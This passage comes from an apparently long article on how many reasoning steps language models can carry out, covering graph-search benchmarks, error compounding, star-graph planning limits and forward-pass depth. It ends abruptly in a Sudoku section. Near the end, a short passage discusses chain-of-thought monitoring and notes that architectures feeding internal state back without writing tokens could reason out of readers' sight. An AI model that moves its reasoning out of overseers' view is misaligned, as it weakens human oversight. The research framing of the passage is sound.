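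The two measures differ if we add the edges 6 → 7, 7 → 8, 8 → 9 and 9 → 10 and make 10 the goal. The distance rises to 6. In the third round, the search reaches only 7, because node 1 is a dead end. Every path still open begins with 3, so the search can stop, and the lookahead is 3.

Random graphs rarely require much lookahead. In a graph with N nodes, where each pair is joined with probability p, the average distance is about

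(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 1/2.

NLGraph, a 2023 benchmark, uses such graphs. Its hard set has at least 26 nodes per graph and a p of at least 0.3, so the average distance is at most about 1.8. Lookahead cannot exceed distance, so the average lookahead is also below 2. On this set, DeepSeek R1 gave a correct path in 96% of cases and OpenAI's o3-mini in 99%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o. Because the searches are so short, these scores are little evidence of how the models would perform on longer ones.

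### Equations between variables

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, also used random graphs but varied the edge probability p over its whole range. In their Equivalence Class Problem, the prompt lists equations such as a1 = a2 and a2 = a3, and the model has to say whether two variables are equal. Each variable is a node, and each equation is an undirected edge. Each pair of the n variables gets an equation with probability p.

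Each variable appears in p(n − 1) equations on average. When this average is below 1, chains of equations tend to stop early, as chains of implications do in 2-SAT at low density. When p is about 1/n, the average reaches 1 and a giant component, a connected group containing a large share of the variables, starts to form.

The second value is the point at which the whole graph becomes connected. Just before that point, the graph is usually disconnected only because some variable appears in no equation. The expected number of such variables is n(1 − p)^(n−1), or roughly n · e^(−p(n−1)), which falls to 1 at p = ln n / (n − 1). For 144 variables, the largest size in the main experiments, the two thresholds are as follows.

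| Threshold | p | Equations in the prompt | Equations per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.007 | about 72 | 1 |
| ln n / (n − 1) | 0.035 | about 358 | 5 |

Chains are longest near the first threshold, where a connected pair is usually linked by only one route. Each added equation can create a shorter route. At the second threshold, the formula for average distance gives only about 3.2 steps.

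DeepSeek V3.2 without its reasoning mode made the most errors near the second threshold, where it was wrong on more than 80% of questions. The May 2025 version of the reasoning model R1 made the most errors nearer the first threshold, where it was wrong on only about 3.4%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that V3.2 is overwhelmed by "structural chaos" while R1 is limited by the length of the chain.

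The location of V3.2's peak has a simpler explanation. Suppose a model answers "yes" only if the prompt lists the exact equation it is asked about. Near the first threshold, most pairs of variables are not equal, so this rule is usually right. At the second threshold, nearly 99% of pairs are equal but only 3.5% are listed, so the rule is wrong about 95% of the time. At p = 0.5, all pairs are equal and half are listed, so the error rate falls to 50%. The rule does worst just above the connectivity threshold, close to where V3.2 did.

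A model that follows the chains but makes occasional mistakes should instead do worst where the chains are longest, as R1 did. Where errors peak is therefore useful evidence. A low error rate alone would not distinguish careful chaining from correctly guessing which answer is more common.

Error rates by depth support the same conclusion. V3.2 was wrong on about 4.4% of pairs one step apart, 58% of those two steps apart and 85% of those three steps apart. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so at three steps V3.2 must have been answering "no" most of the time. R1's error rate rose from about 0.04% at three steps to 0.78% at seven.

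V3.2 did no better when the prompt stated that a = b and b = c imply a = c, and worked examples made little difference. It did better when the researchers described the problem in terms of connected parts of a graph. The original wording may therefore not have triggered a method that V3.2 could partly apply.

With reasoning on, V3.2's highest error rate at 144 variables was about 1%, as was GPT-5-mini's. Gemini 3 Flash, which Zheng and colleagues class as a non-reasoning model, reached about 22%. The contrast between V3.2's two modes suggests that most of its errors came from answering without working through the links. R1 also reasons, but it was still wrong on more than 10% of questions near the transition with 200 variables, even when each prompt contained only one question.

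### Graphs with a chosen lookahead

Even near the first threshold, random graphs of this size rarely contain very long chains. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore built DeepRD, the Deep Reasoning Dataset, where they could set the lookahead L directly. Their generator creates a path of L edges from start to goal and adds wrong branches of about the same length, so that B edges leave the start node. It then attaches more nodes at random, undoing any addition that changes the lookahead. It also shuffles the node numbers and discards any graph with more than one path to the goal. These precautions keep a model from picking the right branch by its length or numbering.

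DeepRD has ten graphs for each combination of a lookahead between 2 and 800 and a B of 2, 4, 8 or 16. It presents each graph in two ways. In the symbolic version, the prompt lists the edges, and the model has to give the whole path. In the prose version, each node becomes an invented adjective and each edge a rule, such as "Everyone that is inesam is imuack". The model only has to name the next step in a proof.

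In the symbolic version, accuracy fell abruptly to zero for all the models. The drop came at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200 for the reasoning models R1 and o3-mini, and earlier when there were more branches. The non-reasoning models V3 and GPT-4o failed at smaller lookaheads. Rameshkumar and colleagues ran the more expensive o3 only on small subsets. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it solved 10% of the graphs with two branches and none of the others.

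Accuracy fell much earlier in the prose version, at lookaheads of about 16 to 32 for the reasoning models. It did not always fall to zero, because a model that picks one of B branches at random is right with probability 1/B. Accuracy settled at about 50% with two branches and about 25% with four, so a score of 50% on two-branch problems at a lookahead of 500 is not evidence of reasoning. At B = 16, guessing gives an accuracy of about 6%, which is hard to detect with ten problems per setting because a guessing model will get all ten wrong about half the time.

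Guessing almost never succeeds in the symbolic version, because a model that picks the right branch by luck must still trace it to the end. The prose version scores only the next step, which makes the earlier collapse there more striking. But the prose prompts are also much longer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of wording from that of length.

Lookahead and length also rise together within each version. A graph with a lookahead of 100 has at least 201 nodes with two branches and at least 1,601 with sixteen, so the earlier failures on graphs with more branches could come partly from the size of the graph. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) used a modified DeepRD to train a small model to name the next step at lookaheads of up to 256, so lookahead itself may not be the obstacle.

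### Long chains without branches

Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested unbranched chains of 2 to 1,536 edges, which require no search or backtracking. The models did better on these chains than on graphs with two branches, but they still failed on long chains. But when the prompt listed the edges in path order, all the models were nearly perfect.

The ordered and shuffled prompts contain the same edges, and the correct path is equally long in both, so text length alone cannot explain the failures. In the shuffled list, a model has to find each next edge among hundreds of others, while in the ordered list it can just copy. Rameshkumar and colleagues take the result as evidence that the limit lies in reasoning ability. A narrower reading is that the models could not repeat a simple lookup hundreds of times without a mistake.

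Chains also show that the right measure of depth depends on the answer required. Naming the next node takes one round of search, so lookahead is the better measure for that task. Writing out the full path takes one lookup per edge, so distance is the better measure there.

Output limits, a central issue in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, do not explain the collapse here. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their limits, and beyond a certain lookahead the models wrote less as the problems got deeper, although carrying out the whole search would have required writing more.

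### Missed edges and early stops

To see how R1 went wrong, Rameshkumar and colleagues read its reasoning on graphs with three branches and lookaheads of at least 300. They chose 20 cases in which R1 found no path and 20 in which it gave a wrong one. The table shows how many traces contained each type of error; some contained more than one.

| Error | "No path" answers | Wrong paths |
|---|---|---|
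| Overlooked a listed edge partway along | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked an edge leaving the start node | 5 | 3 |
| Made up an edge | 2 | 16 |

In the "no path" cases, R1 usually overlooked an edge on the correct branch and then followed another branch correctly to its end. In one trace, it found an edge from node 220 and wrongly concluded that the node had no others. The steps after such a mistake can all be consistent, so a reader who checks only those steps can miss it. In 11 of the 20 wrong paths, R1 both overlooked an edge and made one up.

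Newer models also answer "no path" too readily. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) tested eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families on real citations between scientific papers. Two papers are connected if a chain of citations links them, in either direction. Each graph has separate parts of 100 to 250 papers, and most prompts were about 200,000 tokens long, including unrelated text. Depth is the number of papers on the path and ranges from 4 to 32, so a depth of 32 means 31 links.

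In a "no" question, the start and the target paper are in different parts of the graph. Both parts are generated by the same sampling procedure, so their size and shape do not reveal the answer. At depths of 16 and 32, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every question and did no better than chance.

Tran and Saparov then used multiple-choice questions with four papers, exactly one of which was connected to the start. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the right one 68% of the time, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model 72%. When they added the option "None of these targets is reachable from the source", which was never correct, the scores fell to 14% and 15%, and both models wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score stayed at 97%.

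The drop is good evidence that Luna and Qwen stop searching early when a negative answer is available, but weaker evidence that they search properly when one isn't. Papers linked by citations tend to be about similar things, so a model could guess the candidate closest in subject to the starting paper, as Tran and Saparov acknowledge. Setting Luna to reason for longer raised its accuracy across all question types from 38% to 48% and used eight times as many tokens, but longer reasoning did not consistently help the other two models tested.

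### How small slips add up

A model that knows the right method can still fail on a long chain if it occasionally makes a mistake. Suppose it carries out each step correctly with probability p, the steps are independent, and it never recovers from an error. It gets two steps right with probability p · p, three with probability p · p · p, and in general

accuracy after N steps = p^N.

With p = 0.99, accuracy is about 60% after 50 steps and 13% after 200. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s:

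N = ln s / ln p.

If errors at each step are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. Two models with nearly equal single-step accuracy can therefore differ tenfold in the length of chain they can handle.

The formula p^N, where p is the accuracy per step and N is the number of steps, can be checked without fitting anything, because doubling the number of steps should square the accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time at ten steps should be right 64% of the time at twenty and 41% at forty. If the model guesses among B answers after a wrong step, accuracy is p^N + (1 − p^N)/B. With p = 0.99, 50 steps and two possible answers, accuracy is about 80%, so correct guesses can hide many failures.

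If a model's only problem is occasional slips, its accuracy on single steps also predicts its accuracy on longer chains. V3.2 was right on 95.6% of one-step equations, so it should have been right on about 91% of two-step questions and 87% of three-step ones. Its actual scores were about 42% and 15%. Accumulated slips cannot explain such a large drop, so V3.2 either lacked a method for joining equations or did not apply it.

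R1 fits the formula better, but not exactly. An error rate of 0.04% at three steps corresponds to about 0.013% per step, which would give 0.09% at seven steps, but the measured rate was 0.78%. Finding a seven-step connection may require exploring many side branches that are not included in the path length, and each is another chance to overlook an equation.

The abrupt collapse on DeepRD is compatible with accumulated slips. With p = 0.99, accuracy falls from 73% at 32 steps to 28% at 128 and 8% at 256, which looks abrupt on a graph where each mark doubles the depth. To tell whether R1's method broke down at a lookahead of 100, we would need its error rate per lookup, which the share of solved graphs does not provide.

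### When a mistake makes the next one likelier

The assumption that steps are independent often fails. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn, they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right, but their accuracy on individual steps declined as the conversation went on.

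To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. This happened even in very large models, which had little trouble with long, error-free histories. Accuracy in such models therefore falls faster than p^N. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

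However, writing out steps does not always help. *When Reasoning Collapses* (Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) compared direct-answer prompts with step-by-step reasoning prompts on questions about family relations and logical rules. The reasoning prompts gave small gains at shallow depths, but these weakened and often reversed on deeper questions. GPT-5 reached 90% on logical rules at depth four when it answered directly, while its accuracy with the reasoning prompt fell below the baseline beyond depth two. GPT-5's results are hard to interpret because it is a reasoning model and may work through a problem before answering, whichever prompt it receives.

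Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, gave an earlier account of how errors spread. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They represented each calculation as a graph of intermediate results and sorted the mistakes into three types:

- A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs.
- A propagation error is a correct calculation from wrong inputs.
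- A restoration error is a correct result that comes from a wrong calculation.

Nearly all results in the first layers of the graph were fully correct, but the share fell towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models could do single steps but failed to plan and combine them. They argued that the models relied on matching fragments of calculations from their training data, and found that such fragments appeared more often in that data for problems the models got right.

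However, a model whose errors are mostly propagation errors may still have a method. In a chain of 50 steps, one slip at step 5 produces one local error and 45 propagation errors, even if the model makes no other mistake. The restoration errors are better evidence that the model memorised answers. When GPT-3, trained on smaller problems, correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, its written calculation contained at least one error in 82.3% of cases.

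Dziri and colleagues also allowed for lucky recoveries in their theory. Let ε be the chance of a new mistake at each step and c the chance of getting back to the correct value after one. If s is the probability of being right after N steps, the probability after one more step is

s · (1 − ε) + (1 − s) · c.

After many steps, accuracy settles at c / (c + ε). With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.001, it levels off at about 9% instead of falling to zero.

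### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted p^N to five models that answered without extended reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used three tasks and varied the number of steps from 5 to 50, with 40 trials for each model, task and length:

- **Grid.** The model tracks a 3 × 3 grid of digits through rotations, shifts and swaps.
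- **Pointers.** The model tracks seven variables, each holding a different digit, as they change.
- **Alliances.** Each step makes two of ten agents allies or rivals, and the model has to work out every relation that follows. At the end, it answers a question about one pair.

Chapra and colleagues report that the formula explains more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on the first two tasks. The table shows some of the observed scores, each followed by the value of p^N for the fitted p, all as percentages.

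| Model and task | Fitted p | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, pointers | 0.987 | 98 / 94 | 90 / 88 | 68 / 77 | 55 / 52 |
| DeepSeek, pointers | 0.955 | 38 / 79 | 30 / 63 | 53 / 40 | 13 / 10 |
| Claude, grid | 0.929 | 58 / 69 | 25 / 48 | 8 / 23 | 10 / 3 |
| Claude, alliances | 0.863 | 35 / 48 | 5 / 23 | 0 / 5 | 5 / 0 |

The formula fits Claude's results on pointers well but the other rows much less well, even allowing for a margin of about 15 points on many scores. DeepSeek's accuracy on pointers stayed between 30% and 53% from 5 to 35 steps, without a steady decline. This looks more like a problem that affects some trials from the start, such as misreading an operation, than a small risk of error at every step. The single fitted p of 0.955 does not distinguish between the two.

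No model did well on alliances beyond five steps. Chapra and colleagues attribute this to the transformer architecture, which they argue is poorly suited to keeping many connected relations consistent. They also found that labeling each agent's position in the prompt raised Claude's accuracy at 15 steps from 0% to 20%, so at least part of the difficulty depends on how the problem is presented.

The steps are also much larger on this task. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and one new alliance can change many of them. If Claude had to check all 45 after each update, an accuracy of 99.7% per pair would give about 86% per update, which matches its fitted p. The depth is therefore greater than the number of updates, and the low ceiling may be due to the amount of work in each step rather than a special weakness in this kind of reasoning.

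Chapra and colleagues also compared the models' written steps with the correct ones. Across the three tasks, 14.5% of correct final answers followed at least one wrong intermediate step. Claude gave only 25 correct answers on alliances, and in 14 of them it had made at least one mistake in working through the updates.

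## How many steps a model can take without writing them down

Most of the models in the previous section could write out their search. A model that has to answer immediately must do all the work in one forward pass. Each layer processes the whole text at once, but its results can reach an earlier layer only through a written token. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence, although it can do many in parallel.

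### Counting the steps in a forward pass

Layers are an awkward unit for measuring this limit because each contains many operations. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead break a network down into gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums can be added together. Adding n numbers has a depth of log2(n), rounded up.

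For Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the depth between one token and the next is at most

11,322 + 20 · log2(T),

where T is the number of tokens in the text. This comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, so a longer prompt gives the model more room for parallel work but hardly any more steps in sequence. The figure is an upper bound on arithmetic operations, and following one link in a graph takes many of those, so it does not tell us how many links a model can follow.

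Complexity theory gives a coarser limit. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or majority gates, which output "true" if most of their inputs are true. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that standard transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, as Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Complexity theorists generally believe that TC0 does not include the problem of deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a graph. Transformers can solve this problem if their number of layers grows logarithmically with the input's length.

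A transformer can solve a much wider range of problems when it writes out its steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a transformer with a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

### What the worst-case results leave open

The TC0 result applies to problems that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. It does not apply to a graph with 13 nodes, for which a large enough network could in principle store every answer in a table. It also covers only the worst case. Random graphs usually have short paths, so a network with few layers may solve nearly all of them, including large ones.

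Ye and colleagues found an exact limit for a simplified transformer. With L layers, it can determine which nodes are connected in any graph where connected nodes are at most 3^L edges apart, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. The model starts with a list for each node, containing the node and its neighbours. In each layer, it expands every node's list by adding all the lists that overlap with it. If the lists cover a distance of r, two nodes with overlapping lists can be up to 2r apart, and the added list reaches r further, so each layer triples the distance. They prove that if the attention weights are never negative, every such model fails on some graph where the farthest connected nodes are 3^L + 1 edges apart.

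A model with enough layers may still fail to learn the method. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes, and the models were almost perfect on new random graphs. But the models got almost no graphs completely right when each graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, although the longest distance in such a graph is only nine.

The analysis of the simplified model suggests a shortcut in which two nodes are treated as probably connected if both have many edges. This works on typical random graphs but fails on graphs made of two chains. Training graphs with distances too long for the model to handle strengthened the shortcut, because the correct method could not solve them. When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs from the training data, both kinds of transformer learned the correct method.

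### The star graph

Counting edges is no help in a star graph. It has a central node and k branches, each a chain of m further nodes. The target is the end of a randomly chosen branch, and the model has to name the first node on the way from the centre to the target. The prompt lists the edges in random order, with random numbers for the nodes. With k = 2 and m = 3, the list might be:

5–9, 7–4, 2–5, 8–1, 7–2, 4–8

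Suppose the centre is 7 and the target is 1. The edges at the centre show that the answer is 2 or 4, and the edge at the target shows that the path ends with 8 and 1. Only the middle edge, 4–8, connects the two ends and shows that the answer is 4. Nodes 2 and 4 each occur twice in the list and begin equally long branches, so a model can't use counts or lengths to tell them apart. If m were 2, the answer would be the node next to the target, which a model could find with a single lookup. When m is 3 or more, a model that looks only at the edges touching the centre and the target can do no better than guess, and it will be right 1/k of the time.

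A star graph's lookahead, meaning the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to find the right next step, is m. Working backwards from the target is simpler, because each node has only one neighbour closer to the centre, so the model never has to choose. A model could also need fewer than m rounds by joining adjacent links in pairs. A result of "seven steps" on this task therefore describes the length of the branch, and the model may have used fewer sequential operations.

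### How a model learns to copy the next node

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used star graphs to show how standard training can prevent a model from learning to plan. Their models had to write the whole path. During training, a language model learns to predict each token from the correct text before it. If the path is 7, 4, 8, 1, the model predicts 8 after being given 7 and 4. It can find the edge that leads outwards from 4 and copy the node at the other end, without using the target. The same trick works for every later node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its coach's involuntary cues.

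Only the first node still requires planning, and it provides a poor training signal. A model has to trace the entire branch to predict that node correctly, and one wrong lookup makes its answer no better than a guess. Suppose the model must find the right operation for each of five lookups, with ten candidates for each. Only one of the 100,000 combinations improves the prediction, and getting four of the five right doesn't improve it at all.

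Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs. All three fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path about as often as random guessing would. To test for the cheat, the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first node. In nearly every setting, the models followed that branch to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the target. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) shows the same pattern during training. The model learned every node on the path except the first, for which its accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance.

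The first step is already a guess, so this failure differs from the gradual build-up of errors on long chains. The same models can learn the task, and did so easily when they had to write the path in reverse, starting from the target. In some of the easier settings, they also learned it when the researchers hid the correct earlier nodes during training, so that the models couldn't copy from them. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that small transformers trained to predict two nodes at once learned to reason backwards from the target.

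### Latent planning capacity

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked the model for only the first node, so it could not copy. They call planning latent if the model does it without writing anything down. They trained each model on a single branch length, so it could not learn short branches first and build on them.

Since guessing is easier with fewer branches, they convert accuracy into a skill score:

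skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Skill is 1 for perfect accuracy and 0 for guessing. A model has latent planning capacity at depth m if its skill is significantly above 0 for at least one of five branch counts (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10). The significance test has a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 100,000 for each branch count, but a model can pass it with low accuracy. On a test of 100 graphs, a model needs 26 correct answers if the graphs have ten branches and 72 if they have two.

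| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

During training, the fine-tuned models first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is equivalent to guessing. They then usually either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or never improved. The size of the graph does not explain the failures, since GPT-4o failed on 13-node graphs with two branches of six nodes but solved 31-node graphs with ten branches of three.

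GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, got worse more gradually. With examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.99 at depth 4, 0.82 at depth 5 and 0.63 at depth 6. Without examples, its official limit of five is probably too low. At depth 6 with ten branches, it got 25 of 100 graphs right, one short of the threshold. Its skill scores for all five branch counts imply about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 from guessing. That difference is far too large to be luck, but the scoring rule doesn't detect it because it tests each branch count separately.

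The limits for the fine-tuned models are also uncertain. At depth 5, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect with four and five branches but at chance with two, three and ten, while GPT-4o was nearly perfect with every number of branches except four. Each result comes from a separately trained model, and a task with two branches should not be harder than one with five, so whether a model learns the method seems to depend partly on luck. With more training runs, some models might learn it at greater depths. More data might also help, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, since they fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 graphs per setting. The small transformer, however, still failed at depth 4 with two or four times as many layers.

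### Working backwards from the target

A transformer uses attention to draw information from other positions in the text, and the attention weights show how strongly it draws on each one. Xu and colleagues measured what share of the small transformer's attention to the edges went to the branch with the target. If attention is spread evenly over k branches, this share is 1/k. The share was almost exactly 1/k in all the settings at depth 4, where the model failed. It was well above 1/k where the model succeeded with three or more branches. With four and five branches, the early layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes progressively closer to the centre, as expected if the model traces the path backwards.

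With two branches, the model succeeded even though it divided its attention evenly between them. It may have followed one branch and chosen the other if the first did not end at the target. Attention weights are only indirect evidence, since a model can attend to a node without using it in the answer.

The errors of the fine-tuned language models also suggest that they trace the path backward from the target. When Xu and colleagues tested the models on branches longer than those in their training data, many wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch. These made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. A model would make this mistake if it traced back from the target but stopped too soon, but not if it guessed among the centre's neighbours.

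The learned method worked beyond the training depth. Models trained at depth 5 were still above chance at depth 8, which Xu and colleagues give as the limit, although one passage in their paper implies depth 9 for GPT-4o. Models trained directly at depths 6, 7 or 8 never got above chance. So the networks could carry out the method at those depths but did not learn it when trained there.

Writing out the steps made the task easy. When Xu and colleagues trained the language models to list the nodes from the target back to the centre, about 20 training updates were enough, and the models were nearly perfect even at depth 20. The researchers then taught the small transformer to write the steps and gradually removed them from its training answers. With two branches, it eventually solved depth 6 without writing any steps, twice the depth it had reached without this training. With more branches,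 this worked only at depth 3.

### Learning from a mixture of depths

Small transformers can learn much deeper searches if their training includes easy problems. Saparov and colleagues, who introduced the lookahead measure in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a six-layer model to name the next node on a path. They generated 883 million graphs with up to 41 nodes and lookaheads spread evenly from 1 to 20, and designed them so that shortcuts would not help. The model was nearly perfect at every lookahead. A model trained on ordinary random graphs did poorly even at a lookahead of 5, because its training data contained few examples that deep.

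Saparov and colleagues then changed the model's internal values one at a time to see which ones affected the answer. In nearly all the graphs they examined, the results fitted a method they call path merging. In this method, the model stores a set of reachable nodes for every node. If node 3 is in node 1's set and node 5 is in node 3's set, the next layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. Merging sets can double the distance they cover in each layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 steps.

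The trained model did not always merge the largest sets available, and did not need to, because it had more layers than its training problems required. This may explain why another model, trained on lookaheads of up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing deeper. The method it learned could work on deeper problems, but the model may have learned it only as well as its training problems required.

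With eight layers, the share of successful training runs fell almost to zero as the maximum graph size grew, and making the network larger did not reliably help. Letting the model write out its search reduced the number of layers it needed, but larger graphs remained difficult. This is consistent with the easy success at depth 20 in the star graphs, because tracing a star graph backwards never involves a choice, while the written searches of Saparov and colleagues required the model to keep track of visited nodes and return to earlier ones.

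### What a network can represent and what training finds

Xu and colleagues explain the conflicting results by distinguishing the methods a network can represent from those it learns in training. When the training problems vary in depth, the model can first learn short searches and then extend the method one step at a time. If every problem has depth 6, the model gets no useful signal until it has the whole method.

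Models trained at depth 5 succeeded on deeper graphs, which supports this explanation, as does the small transformer that reached depth 6 after training with written steps. But the model of Saparov and colleagues differed in more than its mixture of training depths. It was trained on 883 million graphs, while the small transformer of Xu and colleagues was trained repeatedly on the same 100,000. Each position in it could also use the whole prompt, while a position in an ordinary language model can use only the text before it. A better test would train two copies of the same network on equal numbers of star graphs, one at a single depth and the other at a mixture of depths.

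Theory confirms that a small number of layers is not the main obstacle. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved in November 2026 that for any L of at least 3, a transformer with L layers can search with a lookahead of

1 + 2^(L−3).

This gives 2 for three layers, 3 for four, 5 for five, 33 for eight and 129 for ten. The first layer of the construction copies information between neighbouring tokens, and the second gathers each node's direct successors. Each later layer except the last doubles the radius within which the model has computed which nodes are reachable, and the last layer picks the next move. If the model finds no unvisited neighbour that leads to the target within that radius, it continues an ordinary depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes and then backtracks.

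Ma and Sojoudi set the weights in this construction by hand. Their proof that training can find a search method covers only a two-layer model whose first layer is fixed in advance. The construction also lets every position use the whole prompt, and its internal representation must grow with the number of nodes. With this construction, eight layers would be enough for a lookahead of 33, but the eight-layer transformer trained by Xu and colleagues found a method only up to depth 3. The six-layer model of Saparov and colleagues learned a lookahead of 20, while the formula gives 9 for six layers, so the formula is not an upper limit.

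### Chains of facts in current models

There appear to be no published star-graph results for models newer than GPT-5.4. Other tests measure how many facts a model can combine without writing anything down. For example, answering "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires recalling that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions like this with many possible answers, so that guessing the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time.

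| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four facts. Gemini's scores are less certain because users cannot turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning remained hidden.

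The two best scores come from prompts with filler after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini got 46% with two facts and 18% with three. Filler adds no layers and passes no results back to earlier ones, so it probably helps by giving the model more positions for parallel work. A model's score for a given number of steps can therefore change considerably even though its serial depth stays almost the same.

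Difficulty in recalling facts also lowers these scores. When Greenblatt put the necessary facts into the prompt as tables and repeated the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 combined three facts perfectly and four with more than 75% accuracy. This setup is closer to the star graph, where the prompt contains all the edges.

Models seem to learn such combinations only slowly from ordinary pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) tested models on birth years that they could find only by way of another person. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most other models did little better than guessing. Even the largest models lost most of their advantage when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. On the one-step version without background text, every model scored at least 99.1%.

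Xu and colleagues infer that if similar limits apply to other kinds of reasoning, models will have to write out complex plans, which would make reading their chains of thought a more reliable way to monitor them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this depends on the architecture. Some experimental models feed their internal state back into the first layer instead of writing a token, so they can take many more steps in sequence without producing readable text. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026), these models outperformed the others tested, including one trained to write a chain of thought, on problems deeper than those in their training.

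## Sudoku graded by technique and by backtracking

Solving a Sudoku can involve many choices, unlike tracing a star graph backwards, and a wrong choice may not show up until much later. The solver has to fill a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, every column and every 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. As a constraint satisfaction problem, the puzzle has 810 constraints, one for each pair of cells that must differ. Blind guessing almost never works, because a properly made puzzle has exactly one solution and the solver has to write out the whole grid.

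### Propagation and assumption on a small grid

*Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* (Pelánek, 2014) describes two basic techniques. A naked single is a cell with only one possible digit, because the others already occur in its row, column or box. A hidden single is a digit with only one possible cell in some row, column or box. If we write the puzzle as a SAT formula with one variable for each cell-digit pair, both techniques are unit propagation. A naked single comes from a clause such as "this cell holds some digit", and a hidden single from one such as "this row has a 7 somewhere".

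The two grids below use the digits 1 to 4 and 2 × 2 boxes.

```
1 . | . .        1 . | . .
. . | 2 .        . 2 | 1 .
----+----        ----+----
. 3 | . .        2 . | 3 .
. . | . 4        . . | . .
```

Naked singles, cells with only one possible digit, are enough to solve the left grid. There are four at the start: 3 in the top right corner; 4 in row 2, column 2; 1 in row 3, column 3; and 2 in the bottom left corner. Filling them in leaves one possible digit for each of the other eight cells. The solution takes twelve deductions, but its inference depth is only 2 because the deductions within each round do not depend on each other.

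The right grid has one more clue but no naked or hidden single. The cell in row 2, column 1 can hold only 3 or 4, and we have to try one to find out which is right. If it is 3, the 4 in the top left box must go in row 1, and the 4 in column 1 must go in row 4. Column 3 then has no room for a 4, because its two empty cells are in those same rows. So the cell must be 4, which forces a 3 in three other cells. The grid has three solutions, all with a 4 in this cell, whereas a published puzzle would have only one solution.

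### Ways to grade a puzzle

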